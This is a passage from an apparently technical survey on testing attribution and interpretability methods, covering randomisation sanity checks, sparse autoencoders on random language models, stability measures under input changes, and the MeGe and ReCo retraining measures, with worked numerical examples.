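Whether an explanation appears to change can depend on the similarity measure. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), one method's heatmaps had a cosine similarity of 0.963 before and after full randomisation, but their rank correlation was negative and their top 10% of patches overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Cosine similarity is a poor guide here because smooth heatmaps without negative values all point in roughly the same direction. For a method called SplitLRP, *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports a Spearman correlation near 1.00 and a HOG similarity near 0.99 after randomising a network's last three layers, but an SSIM of only about 0.45 to 0.56.

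### Revised tests and what remains of the verdicts

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, propose two revisions. Smooth MPRT (model parameter randomisation test) addresses the problem of noise. It adds slight noise to the input 50 times and averages the 50 heatmaps before comparing the trained and randomised models. In their experiments it also randomises from the bottom layer up. Gradient-based methods did worse under this test, and the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another. Noise therefore explains part of the original differences, but apparently not most of them.

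Efficient MPRT does not compare the two heatmaps pixel by pixel. It randomises the whole model and measures how much more complex the heatmap becomes:

$$\frac{\xi(\hat e)-\xi(e)}{\xi(e)},\qquad \xi(e)=-\sum_{i=1}^{B}p_i\ln p_i$$

Here $e$ is the original explanation, $\hat e$ is the one from the random model, and $p_i$ is the share of attributions that fall into the $i$-th of $B$ ranges of values. If 80% of the pixels fall into one range and 20% into another, the complexity is 0.50. An even split after randomisation raises it to 0.69, for a score of 0.39. The score avoids SSIM's sensitivity to noise but ignores location. A heatmap that moved all its highlights to different pixels without changing their values would score zero.

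Efficient MPRT ranked guided backpropagation above plain gradients, contrary to the 2018 results. No method was best on every dataset and network, and random heatmaps didn't always rank last. Hedström and colleagues found both revisions generally more reliable than the original test, though not in every setting. The explanations from every method they tested, including guided backpropagation, changed at least somewhat when the model was randomised, so every method passed when the test was treated as a yes-or-no check.

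The original verdicts therefore hold only in part. Binder and colleagues also found that guided backpropagation changes little when layers are randomised from the top. But the conclusion that it is independent of the model was too strong, and the test is not a good reason to rank gradients above it. Integrated gradients passes if the comparison keeps the signs. *Playing the network backward* (2026) still randomises layer by layer but leaves out the similarity measure SSIM, citing Binder and colleagues.

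Passing a randomisation test shows only that an explanation depends on the model's weights in some way. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the two original tests necessary but not sufficient. For example, a program that used the weights to seed a random number generator and drew the resulting numbers as a heatmap would pass but explain nothing. Real methods may also need little change to pass. In *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019), gradient × input and LRP passed once they took into account the gradients of all class scores instead of just one. This change may have improved the explanations, but passing alone doesn't show that it did. Passing is a necessary condition only if randomisation changes how the model responds to the input.

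### Sparse autoencoders on random language models

Researchers also use random models to check explanations of what happens inside language models. At each layer, a language model represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rebuild this list from a few patterns in a large dictionary:

$$x\approx\sum_j z_j d_j$$

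Here $x$ is the list of activations, $d_j$ is a pattern and $z_j$ is its strength, which is zero for nearly all patterns on any one token. Researchers call each entry in the dictionary a latent. If a latent is active mainly on phrases about economic growth, they may label it "economic growth" and treat it as a concept that the model uses.

An SAE can have tens of thousands of latents, so researchers use language models to label them. One model reads passages in which a latent is active and writes a description. A model then uses this description to predict where else the latent is active, and the accuracy of its predictions is the latent's automatic interpretability score.

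Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, computed such scores for Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the ordinary models and on three random versions. One version was the model before training. In the other two, they replaced the trained weights with noise of the same mean and variance, but one of these kept the trained embeddings, the numbers that represent each token at the input. As a control, they gave the trained model fresh random numbers each time a token occurred. They scored 100 latents from each SAE.

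On the largest model, the results for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. The gap between trained and random versions was wider for the smallest models. The control suggests why random models score so well. A random network still represents the same word with the same input numbers each time, so a latent can respond to that one word and be easy to describe, even though the model has learned nothing. In the untrained version of the largest model, for example, one latent was active on "papers" and another on "trainers".

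Heap and colleagues could still tell trained models from random ones by measuring how widely each latent's activity spreads over different tokens. They used entropy, $-\sum_t p_t\ln p_t$, where $p_t$ is the share of the latent's activity on token $t$. Entropy is 0 for a latent that responds to a single token and 1.39 for one that responds equally to four. It rose in the later layers of trained models but tended to stay low in random ones. SAEs on trained models had therefore found something different, which the interpretability score did not capture.

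Other scores separate trained from random models better. *SAEBench* (2025) compared trained and random versions of a Pythia model with a billion parameters. The trained model scored far higher on sparse probing, which tests whether a few latents can identify a concept such as sentiment, but only slightly higher on automatic interpretability. The random model did better on a test of whether changing latents affects only the intended concept. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), SAEs on a random GPT-2 also reached high interpretability scores, but their latents did not recur when the SAEs were trained from a different random seed. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for concepts in the activations without using SAEs, and three trained models scored 0.76 to 0.84, while their random counterparts scored 0.60 to 0.68.

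In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the SAE. One version had fixed random patterns, and another had a fixed random rule for when each latent is active. In a "soft-frozen" version, the patterns could move up to about 37 degrees from their random starting directions. The table compares ordinary SAEs with these baselines. Causal editing tests whether swapping latents can, for example, make the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer about the language spoken there.

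| Measure | Ordinary SAE | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of activations explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automatic interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Some of these baselines are only partly random. The soft-frozen version, which produced the 0.79 in the first row, could still learn a good deal. With fully fixed patterns, the explained variance fell to 0.58. Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known patterns, some much more common than others. Three of the four types of SAE recovered only 7–9% of the patterns while explaining 71% of the variance, so a good reconstruction is weak evidence that an SAE has found the right patterns.

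*SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) used an SAE to detect the effects of fine-tuning on a model, then repeated the analysis with a random dictionary. The random dictionary also detected these effects, so the paper does not count the detection as evidence about the SAE's learned features. However, the paper tested only one random dictionary.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns comparison with random models into a statistical test. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found apparent responses to photographs in a dead fish. The test applies the same explanation method to $B$ randomised copies of a model and computes

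$$\hat p=\frac{1+\#\{b:T_b\ge T\}}{B+1}$$

where $T$ measures how well the explanation fits the real model and $T_b$ how well it fits random copy $b$. If 3 of 100 random copies do at least as well as the real model, $\hat p$ is 4/101, or about 0.04.

The paper tried this on probes, simple models that predict a property from a network's activations. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews did better than guessing at every layer of the language model BERT, but they were not significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 randomised copies of the model. Probes for parts of speech beat those on the randomised copies only in the middle layers. In a small Pythia model, the input embeddings of place names already explained about 45% of the variation in the places' coordinates. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained model's final layers did significantly better than the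 random ones.

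## Nearly identical inputs: does the explanation stay the same?

Tests of input stability change the input very slightly and keep the model fixed, unlike randomisation tests. The explanation should hardly change. Stability under retraining and the stability of prototypes need separate measures.

### The largest change per unit of input

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, give two reasons for wanting stable explanations. An explanation that holds for one input but not for its neighbours gives little understanding of the model, and nobody can use it to predict the model's answers to similar inputs. They measure instability at an input $x$ as

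$$\hat L(x)=\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon}\frac{\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|}{\|x-x'\|}$$

where $\phi(x)$ is the attribution for $x$, $x'$ is any input within a small distance $\epsilon$, and $\|\cdot\|$ is ordinary straight-line length. Mathematicians call such a number a local Lipschitz constant. Lower is better, but there is no ideal value, so the measure is useful mainly for comparing methods.

Suppose that a model's score for "panda" depends on how clearly a photograph shows the eye patches ($u$) and the ears ($v$), each on a scale from 0 to 1:

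$$s=\max(0.6u+0.3v,\;0.3u+0.6v)$$

The clearer part counts double, so a gradient explanation is (0.6, 0.3) when the eye patches are clearer and (0.3, 0.6) when the ears are. The photographs (0.51, 0.50) and (0.50, 0.51) both score 0.456 and are 0.014 apart, but their explanations are 0.42 apart, a ratio of 30. $\hat L$ is higher still because it uses the neighbour with the largest ratio. For the first photograph, a neighbour just past the point where both parts are equally clear gives a ratio of almost 60.

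Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola compared seven attribution methods. Two of them, LIME and SHAP, are widely used because they need no access to a model's internals. LIME randomly alters copies of the input, runs the model on them, and fits a simple linear model to the outputs. SHAP estimates each feature's average contribution across many combinations of the other features. Both methods gave stable explanations of a linear model, but their explanations of a small neural network varied considerably between neighbouring inputs.

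Slight changes to images of handwritten digits noticeably altered the explanations from all seven methods, LIME's most of all. In *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018), the same two researchers report an example in which noise moved the predicted probability by at most 0.0001 while the explanations varied considerably. In a test on photographs, a network recognised a bull mastiff with a probability of 0.7308 before a barely visible change and 0.7307 after it, but the two gradient heatmaps looked very different.

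Methods that query the model on altered inputs were generally less stable than those based on gradients. The search for the nearby input where the explanation was least stable was limited to 40 attempts for LIME and SHAP, which are slow, and 200 for the other methods. More attempts can only raise the estimate of instability, so the lower limit did not cause the poor results for LIME and SHAP.

Developers can also train a model to have stable explanations, though this doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing model. The self-explaining networks of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola compute their own attributions, and a penalty during training makes each network behave almost like a linear model around each input. Their explanations were much more stable than the other methods'. On the digits, accuracy fell from 99.11% without the penalty to 98.7% with the strongest one.

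### Heatmaps that shift with invisible changes

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) ran a larger test on 512 ImageNet photographs that a network had classified correctly. They changed the pixels by amounts too small for people to notice, without changing the predicted class. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a method related to LRP, produced heatmaps before and after the change. The researchers compared these using Spearman correlation and the overlap between the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels.

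Moving every pixel randomly up or down by 8 brightness levels reduced the average overlap to less than 30% for all three methods. Changes designed to alter the heatmap had a far greater effect. In a photograph of a truck, such a change moved the highlights to a cloud above it, although the network still recognised the truck. Integrated gradients resisted these changes best. Designed changes also affected explanations that cite the most influential training images. On average, only two of the original top five images remained in the top five.

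Random noise had a smaller visible effect than one might expect from the 30% figure. Ghorbani and colleagues found that random changes left the overall shape of the heatmaps largely intact and disturbed only small areas. A highlight that shifts by a few pixels can lose most of its overlap with the original and still look the same to a viewer. The noise result is therefore mainly a reason not to read much into individual pixels. The designed changes are more worrying because they move whole regions, which could mislead a doctor who uses a heatmap to decide where to take a biopsy, but these changes are unlikely to arise by accident.

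Ghorbani and colleagues think the heatmaps differ because the network itself is fragile, not because the explanation methods are at fault. A gradient heatmap correctly shows how the network responds to tiny changes in each of the two inputs.

### When a faithful explanation should change

In the panda model, clearer eye patches raise the score twice as fast as clearer ears for the photograph at (0.51, 0.50), but only half as fast for the one at (0.50, 0.51). Both gradients are correct, so an explanation that stayed the same would be wrong about at least one photograph.

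Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think the right amount of stability depends on the purpose. A developer looking for bugs may want to see every influence on the output, including erratic ones. Someone who wants to learn what distinguishes pandas needs the features the model uses consistently for similar inputs. For that purpose, they argue, the explanation may need to be even more stable than the model.

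A method can also easily produce explanations that are stable but uninformative. A program that highlights the centre of every photograph has an $\hat L$ of zero. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, point out that a constant explanation is optimal on any measure of this kind. They therefore combine stability with infidelity, which measures how badly attributions predict changes in the model's score. Averaging a method's explanations over a small neighbourhood of the input usually improved both.

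But averaging changes what the explanation describes. If the neighbourhood is much wider than 0.01, the average gradient in the panda model is about (0.45, 0.45) for both photographs. This fairly summarises the surrounding area, but not the model's response at either point. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* concludes that the real conflict is between fidelity at a point and average fidelity around it. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) warns that averaging can drastically reduce faithfulness.

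Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, propose comparing the change in the explanation with the change in the model's behaviour. In one of their examples, a small network assigns slightly altered inputs to the same class as the original, but its internal state for some of them resembles its state for the other class. Their measures of relative stability have the form

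$$\max_{x'}\frac{\left\|\dfrac{\phi(x)-\phi(x')}{\phi(x)}\right\|}{\max\left(D(x,x'),\,\epsilon_{\min}\right)}$$

where $x'$ is a slightly altered input with the same predicted class and the division in the numerator is feature by feature. $D$ is the relative change in the input, the relative change in the network's internal state, or the change in its logits. The small constant $\epsilon_{\min}$ prevents division by zero. Lower values again mean more stability.

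A network could compute the panda score with two internal units. One computes $0.3u+0.6v$, and the other computes $u-v$, with negative values set to zero. The network then adds 0.3 times the second unit to the first. Between the two photographs, the attributions change by −50% and +100%, so the numerator is 1.12.

| Change in the explanation relative to | $D$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.028 | 40 |
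| Internal state | 1.00 | 1.1 |
| Output (with $\epsilon_{\min}=0.001$) | 0 | about 1,100 |

The model's switch from one rule to the other shows up only in its internal state. The output doesn't change, so comparing the explanation with the output makes a correct explanation look extremely unstable. Comparing it with the internal state requires access to the network, and the result depends on which layer the evaluator picks. A constant explanation still scores a perfect zero on all three measures. The numerator can also mislead, because it counts an attribution's rise from 0.001 to 0.002 as a 100% change.

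Agarwal and colleagues tested six explanation methods and a random control on records about loans, bail decisions and incomes, with 50 altered copies of each of 100 test cases per dataset. No method was completely stable. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of several noisy copies of the input, did best on the measures based on the model's internal state and output, by an average of 12.7%. One would expect this from averaging. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves an upper limit on how fast SmoothGrad's explanations can change, and the limit falls as more noise is added. SmoothGrad's stability is therefore not evidence that it is more faithful.

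### Adding features to a rationale

Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, keep the explanation fixed and show the model more of the input. If a few patches of a photograph explain why a model classifies it as a sea turtle, showing it a few more shouldn't change the classification. In one example, the model answered "loggerhead sea turtle" when shown the patches LIME selected as the explanation, but "coral reef" when shown three more.

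A rationale is *hard stable* at radius $r$ if adding up to $r$ features never changes the prediction. Soft stability replaces this yes-or-no condition with a probability, the stability rate:

$$\tau_r=\Pr\left[f(R')=f(R)\right]$$

Here $f(R)$ is the predicted class when the model sees only the rationale $R$, and $R'$ is $R$ with up to $r$ added features, where every possible set of additions is equally likely. DebugML's blog post on the same work, *soft stability*, shows two similar-looking rationales for one image. At radius $r = 2$, the LIME rationale has a stability rate of 0.37 and the SHAP rationale has a rate of 0.76.

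Jin and colleagues divide each image into 196 patches and use the top 25%, or 49, as the rationale. There are about 530,000 ways to add up to three patches, so they test a random sample. To estimate $\tau_r$ to within $\varepsilon$ with a probability of at least $1-\delta$, they need

$$N\ge\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

samples. With $\varepsilon=\delta=0.1$, this comes to 150. If the prediction survives in 143 of them, the estimate is 0.953, and such estimates are off by more than 0.1 at most 10% of the time. The guarantee holds for any model because it depends only on random sampling. An earlier method worked only for models that average their predictions over copies of the input with features randomly removed. When each copy kept a quarter of the features on average, that method could guarantee stability for at most two added features, and the averaging also reduced accuracy.

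Jin and colleagues also use sampling to certify hard stability. If the prediction stays the same for 22 random additions in a row, we can be 90% confident that at most 10% of all additions would change it. This is a weaker result than the name suggests, because some additions could still change the prediction. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that such statistical guarantees may not be enough where someone could deliberately choose the worst case.

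On 2,000 ImageNet photographs, rationales from LIME and SHAP scored higher on soft stability than those from gradient-based methods, and all of them scored higher than random rationales. On tweets, the methods were harder to tell apart. LIME's good result here doesn't conflict with its poor result under small input changes, because soft stability never recomputes the explanation. It is closer to sufficiency, which tests whether the selected evidence is enough for the prediction.

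Like sufficiency, soft stability depends on how the model responds to incomplete inputs, and a rationale that contains the whole input gets a perfect score. The definition also compares the model's prediction on $R'$ with its prediction on $R$, not with its prediction on the full input. If a rationale led the model to classify a picture of a turtle as a coral reef, and adding patches didn't change that answer, the rationale would count as stable. An evaluator should therefore check separately that the rationale preserves the original prediction.

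### Repeated runs on the same input

LIME and SHAP use random samples, so they may explain the same input differently each time they run. Some of LIME's measured instability on nearly identical inputs may come from this sampling, because even a small random difference between two explanations becomes a large ratio when divided by a tiny change in the input.

Running an explanation method repeatedly on the same input isolates the variation that comes from the method itself. An online catalogue of metrics from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, describes studies that count how many runs give identical explanations and others that measure how much each feature's score varies.

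Variation matters less if the ranking of the features survives it. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, run a method 50 times, estimate the distribution of each feature's scores and measure how far the distributions of two features, $p$ and $q$, are separated:

$$d(p,q)=1-\frac{\int\min(p(t),q(t))\,dt}{\int\max(p(t),q(t))\,dt}$$

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. If the scores for a panda's eye patches spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6 and those for its ears between 0.3 and 0.5, half of each distribution overlaps with the other. The distance is then $1-0.5/1.5$, or about 0.67. Conti and colleagues require a distance of at least 0.9 before they trust the order of two features, which for bell-shaped distributions of equal width means that the averages must be about 2.7 standard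 deviations apart. They call an explanation *k-stable* if $k$ is the largest number of top features whose distributions are all at least 0.9 apart from one another.

They tested LIME, SHAP and DiCE on four datasets of tabular records. With a random forest as the model, SHAP's $k$ was at least as high as LIME's for every tested record about diabetes or customer churn, 96% of those about mobile phones and 74% of those about heart disease. DiCE, which looks for changes to the input that would alter the prediction, was often no better than random scores. SHAP's advantage depends partly on its settings, because on the diabetes and churn data it used enough samples to give practically the same result every time.

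Features that are hard to rank individually may still be separable from the rest as a group. On the churn data, LIME's top six features were clearly separated from the rest for about 60% of customers, but its top four for only about 30%. The measure describes the reliability of a single run, so averaging many runs may give a reliable order for two features even when their distributions overlap.

A method that gives each feature a different arbitrary score, and repeats those scores every time, gets a perfect result, as Conti and colleagues point out. A faithful method can do badly if two features have nearly the same influence. If the eye patches and ears influence the model equally, their scores should overlap, and a low $k$ is then correct.

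## Retraining on slightly different data: the MeGe and ReCo measures

Another way to test an explanation is to retrain the model on slightly different data and explain the same input again. A network that learned from thousands of photographs to recognise pandas by their eye patches should still do so after some of those photographs are removed, and its explanations should hardly change. Fel and Vigouroux based two measures on this idea, mean generalizability (MeGe) and relative consistency (ReCo). They later extended the work with Rémi Cadène and Thomas Serre in *How Good Is Your Explanation?* (2022).

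They first expect trustworthy explanations to show similar evidence for photographs of the same class that the model classifies correctly. When the model misclassifies a photograph, its explanation should show different evidence.

### Why the measures use one image at a time

*Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024), a doctoral thesis that includes this work, explains why directly comparing the heatmaps of many different pandas fails as a test. The comparison can miss matches when the eyes are at different pixels, and it can find false ones because the same pixels may show an eye in one photograph and a paw in another.

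Fel and Vigouroux therefore keep the image the same and change the model. They borrow the idea of algorithmic stability from learning theory, where Olivier Bousquet and André Elisseeff defined it in 2002. A training algorithm is uniformly stable if

$$\sup_x\left|\ell(\mathcal{A}(x;D),y)-\ell(\mathcal{A}(x;D'),y)\right|\le\xi$$

Here $\mathcal{A}(x;D)$ is the prediction for $x$ after training on the dataset $D$, and $D'$ differs from $D$ by at most one example. The loss $\ell$ penalises wrong predictions, $y$ is the correct label and $\xi$ is a small constant. If the condition holds, no single example has much influence on the model, so the model is less likely to have merely memorised its training data.

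MeGe is based on the same reasoning, applied to explanations instead of losses. The explanation for a photograph should be about the same whether or not that photograph was in the training data. If it changes drastically, the model probably learned something specific to that photograph. If it stays the same, the model must have been able to learn to use the same evidence from other photographs.

### Training on five folds

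Retraining a network once for every photograph would take far too long, so Fel and Vigouroux leave out photographs in large groups. The procedure has four steps:

1. Divide the dataset at random into five equal parts, called folds.
2. Train five models with the same architecture. Each model learns from four folds and leaves out a different one. Their accuracy on test images should be similar.
3. For each image, take the one model that did not see it during training. Compare its explanation with those of the other four models, which gives four distances.
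4. Put a distance into the set $S^=$ if both models classified the image correctly and into $S^{\ne}$ if exactly one did. Discard it if both were wrong.

The procedure never compares two models that were both trained on the image, since their explanations might match only because both models memorised it. The distance between two explanations is $1-|\rho|$, where $\rho$ is their Spearman correlation. The researchers also considered a distance based on the overlap between highlighted areas, but it was unstable when those areas were small. The earth mover's distance, which measures how far the highlights would have to move to match, took too long to compute.

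Any two of the five models share three of their four training folds, so a quarter of the training data differs between them. This is a much larger change than removing one photograph.

The heatmaps compared in $S^{\ne}$ might also differ only because they explain the scores of different classes. Each heatmap explains the class its own model predicted, so if one model predicts "panda" and the other "black bear", their heatmaps could differ even if the two models work in much the same way.

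### The two formulas

MeGe turns the average distance in $S^=$ into a similarity:

$$\text{MeGe}=\frac{1}{1+\frac{1}{|S^=|}\sum_{\delta\in S^=}\delta}$$

It is 1 if the explanations never change, and it falls as the average distance grows.

ReCo measures how well a single threshold $\lambda$ separates the two sets. Ideally, all distances between models that are both right lie below the threshold, and all distances between models that contradict each other lie above it. With $S$ for the two sets combined, the formulas in Fel's thesis are

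$$\text{TPR}(\lambda)=\frac{|\{\delta\in S^=:\delta\le\lambda\}|}{|\{\delta\in S:\delta\le\lambda\}|},\qquad \text{TNR}(\lambda)=\frac{|\{\delta\in S^{\ne}:\delta>\lambda\}|}{|\{\delta\in S:\delta>\lambda\}|}$$

$$\text{ReCo}=\max_{\lambda}\;\text{TPR}(\lambda)+\text{TNR}(\lambda)-1$$

A score of 1 means perfect separation. Fel and Vigouroux chose this form over standard measures of the difference between two distributions because those measures can also give a good score when models that contradict each other give the more similar explanations.

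Suppose $S^=$ contains the distances 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, and $S^{\ne}$ contains 0.25 and 0.6. The average of $S^=$ is 0.2, so MeGe is $1/1.2$, or about 0.83. For ReCo, the evaluator tries each distance as the threshold. No distance is above 0.6, so the TNR formula, as printed, is undefined at that threshold.

| Threshold | TPR as printed | TNR as printed | ReCo as printed | ReCo with the usual rates |
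|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1/1 | 2/5 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 0.20 | 3/3 | 2/3 | 0.67 | **0.75** |
| 0.25 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.30 | 4/5 | 1/1 | **0.80** | 0.50 |

The last column differs because the printed formulas labeled true positive rate and true negative rate divide by the number of distances on one side of the threshold. The usual rates divide by the sizes of $S^=$ and $S^{\ne}$, and they give a ReCo of 0.75 instead of 0.80.

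The difference can be much larger. Suppose that $S^=$ has 950 distances and $S^{\ne}$ has 50, and that they are thoroughly mixed, except that the largest distance belongs to $S^{\ne}$. With a threshold just below it, the printed formula gives $950/999+1/1-1$, or 0.95, which looks almost perfect but depends on a single outlier. At the same threshold, the usual rates give $950/950+1/50-1$, or 0.02.

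It therefore matters which version the experiments used. Fel's thesis refers readers to the Xplique software library for the code, but the library's documentation, DEEL's *API: Metrics* page, lists MeGe without a formula and does not mention ReCo.

SmoothGrad's reported ReCo of only 0.02 on ImageNet suggests that the experiments used the usual rates, not the printed formula. Under the printed formula, if the smallest distance belongs to $S^=$, setting the threshold there gives a TPR of 1 and a TNR of roughly the proportion of all distances that belong to $S^{\ne}$. ReCo must then be at least that high. The ImageNet models misclassified about 12% of test images, so this proportion was probably well above 0.02. This isn't proof, because the smallest distance may have belonged to $S^{\ne}$.

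Using both measures guards against one obvious way to game MeGe. A program that always highlights the centre of the photograph gets a perfect MeGe of 1. But the distances between its explanations are all zero, including those in $S^{\ne}$, so no threshold separates the two sets and its ReCo with the usual rates is 0.

### Testing the measures on degraded models

Fel and Vigouroux first checked whether the scores fall when models get worse. They used four image datasets: 50 randomly chosen ImageNet classes, CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), EuroSAT (satellite images) and Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale images of clothing). They trained a 50-layer network for ImageNet and 18-layer networks for the others, then explained the networks' predictions with seven attribution methods and a random control.

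They then damaged the models with noisy layers or wrong training labels, at strengths of 5%, 10% and 30%. The check covered 175 models, including the undamaged ones.

MeGe and ReCo fell for all seven methods as the damage increased, while faithfulness correlation barely changed. The new measures therefore respond to whether the model has learned evidence that persists through retraining, which faithfulness correlation misses.

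But this test is fairly easy to pass. Adding separate random noise to five networks makes them less alike, so their explanations should differ more, whatever evidence the networks use. Fel's thesis therefore calls the test necessary but not sufficient.

### Choosing an explanation method

Fel and Vigouroux recommend checking faithfulness first, then using MeGe and ReCo to choose among the methods that score well on it. On ImageNet, Grad-CAM and RISE were nearly tied on faithfulness, at 0.69 and 0.67. RISE had the higher MeGe (0.66 against 0.34) and the higher ReCo (0.59 against 0.35), so the researchers preferred it.

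That choice would not carry over to the other datasets. On CIFAR-10, Grad-CAM did better than RISE on all three measures. On EuroSAT, Grad-CAM had a MeGe of 0.67 and a ReCo of 0.59, while RISE had 0.39 and 0.34. The researchers conclude that the right method depends on the model and the dataset.

MeGe is also biased towards methods that multiply gradients by pixel values. On Fashion-MNIST, integrated gradients and gradient × input both scored 0.90, while plain gradients scored 0.30. These images have large black areas where the multiplied attributions are always zero, so the explanations for all five models match there regardless of what the models learned. Fel and Vigouroux acknowledge that multiplication inflates the MeGe of these two methods. The same multiplication worsened their results in the randomisation tests.

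Some of the MeGe scores are also lower than the published definition allows. The distance $1-|\rho|$ is at most 1, so the average of $S^=$ cannot exceed 1 and MeGe cannot fall below 0.5. But Grad-CAM scored 0.34 on ImageNet, integrated gradients scored 0.40 on EuroSAT, and SmoothGrad scored 0.36 on Fashion-MNIST. The 0.30 for plain gradients would require an average distance of 2.33.

The paper's appendix gives the same distance and does not explain these scores. Even without the absolute value, the distance $1-\rho$ can only reach 2, which lowers the minimum MeGe to 0.33, still higher than 0.30. The experiments probably used a different distance or scale from the one in the text. If every experiment used the same distance and scale, the scores can still show which method changed less, but a reader cannot convert them into rank correlations or compare them with new results based on the published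 formula.

### Networks that cannot react sharply

The researchers also used the measures to look for models that are easier to explain. They trained 1-Lipschitz networks on CIFAR-10. A function $f$ is 1-Lipschitz if

$$|f(x_1)-f(x_2)|\le|x_1-x_2|$$

for every pair of inputs, which means that its output never changes by more than its input does. A tiny change to a photograph therefore cannot cause a large jump in such a network's scores. The table compares these networks with ordinary 18-layer ones of similar accuracy, about 78%. Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM that weights the network's internal features differently.

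| Explanation method | MeGe, ordinary | MeGe, 1-Lipschitz | ReCo, ordinary | ReCo, 1-Lipschitz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Gradient × input | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| RISE | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.24 |

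Six of the seven methods improved on both measures. SmoothGrad's ReCo rose from 0.15 to 0.90, which means its explanations had hardly separated agreement from contradiction before and now separated them almost completely. Grad-CAM barely changed, and Grad-CAM++ got much worse. Fel and Vigouroux conclude that researchers should look for models that are easier to explain as well as better explanation methods.

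The Lipschitz condition alone cannot account for the improvement. Dividing an ordinary network's scores by a large enough constant would make the network 1-Lipschitz, but the order of the pixels in its gradient heatmaps would stay the same, and so would the Spearman correlation. A 1-Lipschitz model's explanations can also change abruptly. The panda model with the score $\max(0.6u+0.3v,\;0.3u+0.6v)$ is 1-Lipschitz, because its gradient has a length of only 0.67, yet its explanation jumps when the ears become clearer than the eye patches. If the constraint helps, it must change what the network learns in training.

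The 1-Lipschitz networks also had only three convolutional layers (layers that scan the image for local patterns), far fewer than the ordinary networks. A smaller network may have fewer ways to solve the task, and this alone could make five retrained copies more alike. Training an unconstrained network with the same three layers would show how much of the improvement comes from the constraint.

### From one image to a whole class

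MeGe directly measures retraining stability, which concerns one panda image at a time. It measures same-class consistency only indirectly, and a model can have either property without the other.

A network might recognise 500 of 1,000 panda photographs by the eye patches, 300 by the bamboo and 200 by the snow in the background. Each of the five folds then contains about 100, 60 and 40 photographs of the three kinds. Leaving out one fold still leaves plenty of each kind, so all five networks can learn the same three rules. The explanation for any one photograph then hardly changes from one network to another, and MeGe is close to 1. But the explanations for the class point to three different things, and two of them, the bamboo and the snow, aren't part of the animal.

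A high MeGe rules out the possibility that networks learned to use the evidence in a photograph only from that photograph. Networks that never saw it use the same evidence as networks that did, so they must have learned to use that evidence from other photographs. MeGe cannot show whether those other photographs are most of the class or a small group within it.

The opposite can also happen. One network might recognise every panda by its eyes, while another, trained on different folds, recognises every panda by its ears. Each network's explanations would be consistent within the class, but the two heatmaps for any photograph would differ greatly, so MeGe would be low.

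ReCo has a similar gap. It compares a model that classifies a photograph correctly with another model that misclassifies it. The original criterion concerns a single model, whose evidence should differ between the pandas it recognises and the animals it mistakes for pandas. Suppose a model correctly identifies most pandas by the bamboo and also calls a black bear a panda because it is standing in bamboo. Its explanations show the same evidence for the correct and incorrect answers, so a user cannot tell from them which answers are correct. ReCo checks only whether other models that recognised the bear have different explanations.

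### Equally accurate models with different reasons

One objection to MeGe is that a low score may reflect a real difference between equally accurate models, as in the example of eyes and ears. A method that hid this difference would score higher but be worse.

Fel and Vigouroux could answer that MeGe is meant to evaluate models as well as explanation methods. Fel's thesis presents the measures as a way to find models with better explanations. On this view, if the evidence a model relies on changes whenever someone replaces a quarter of the training data, the training method is unreliable, even if each explanation is accurate. This is a good answer for a developer choosing between two architectures. It is less helpful to a doctor who uses one finished model and wants to know whether it relied on the tumour, because the evidence used by retrained versions doesn't settle that.

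Even models trained on identical data can end up with different explanations, because training a neural network involves random choices, such as the order in which it sees the examples. In *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026) studied this in language models that classify texts. For each dataset, they trained 200 models, changing only the random seed, the number that determines all the random choices. They kept the models whose accuracy did not differ significantly, and generated explanations only for texts that all of these models put in the same class.

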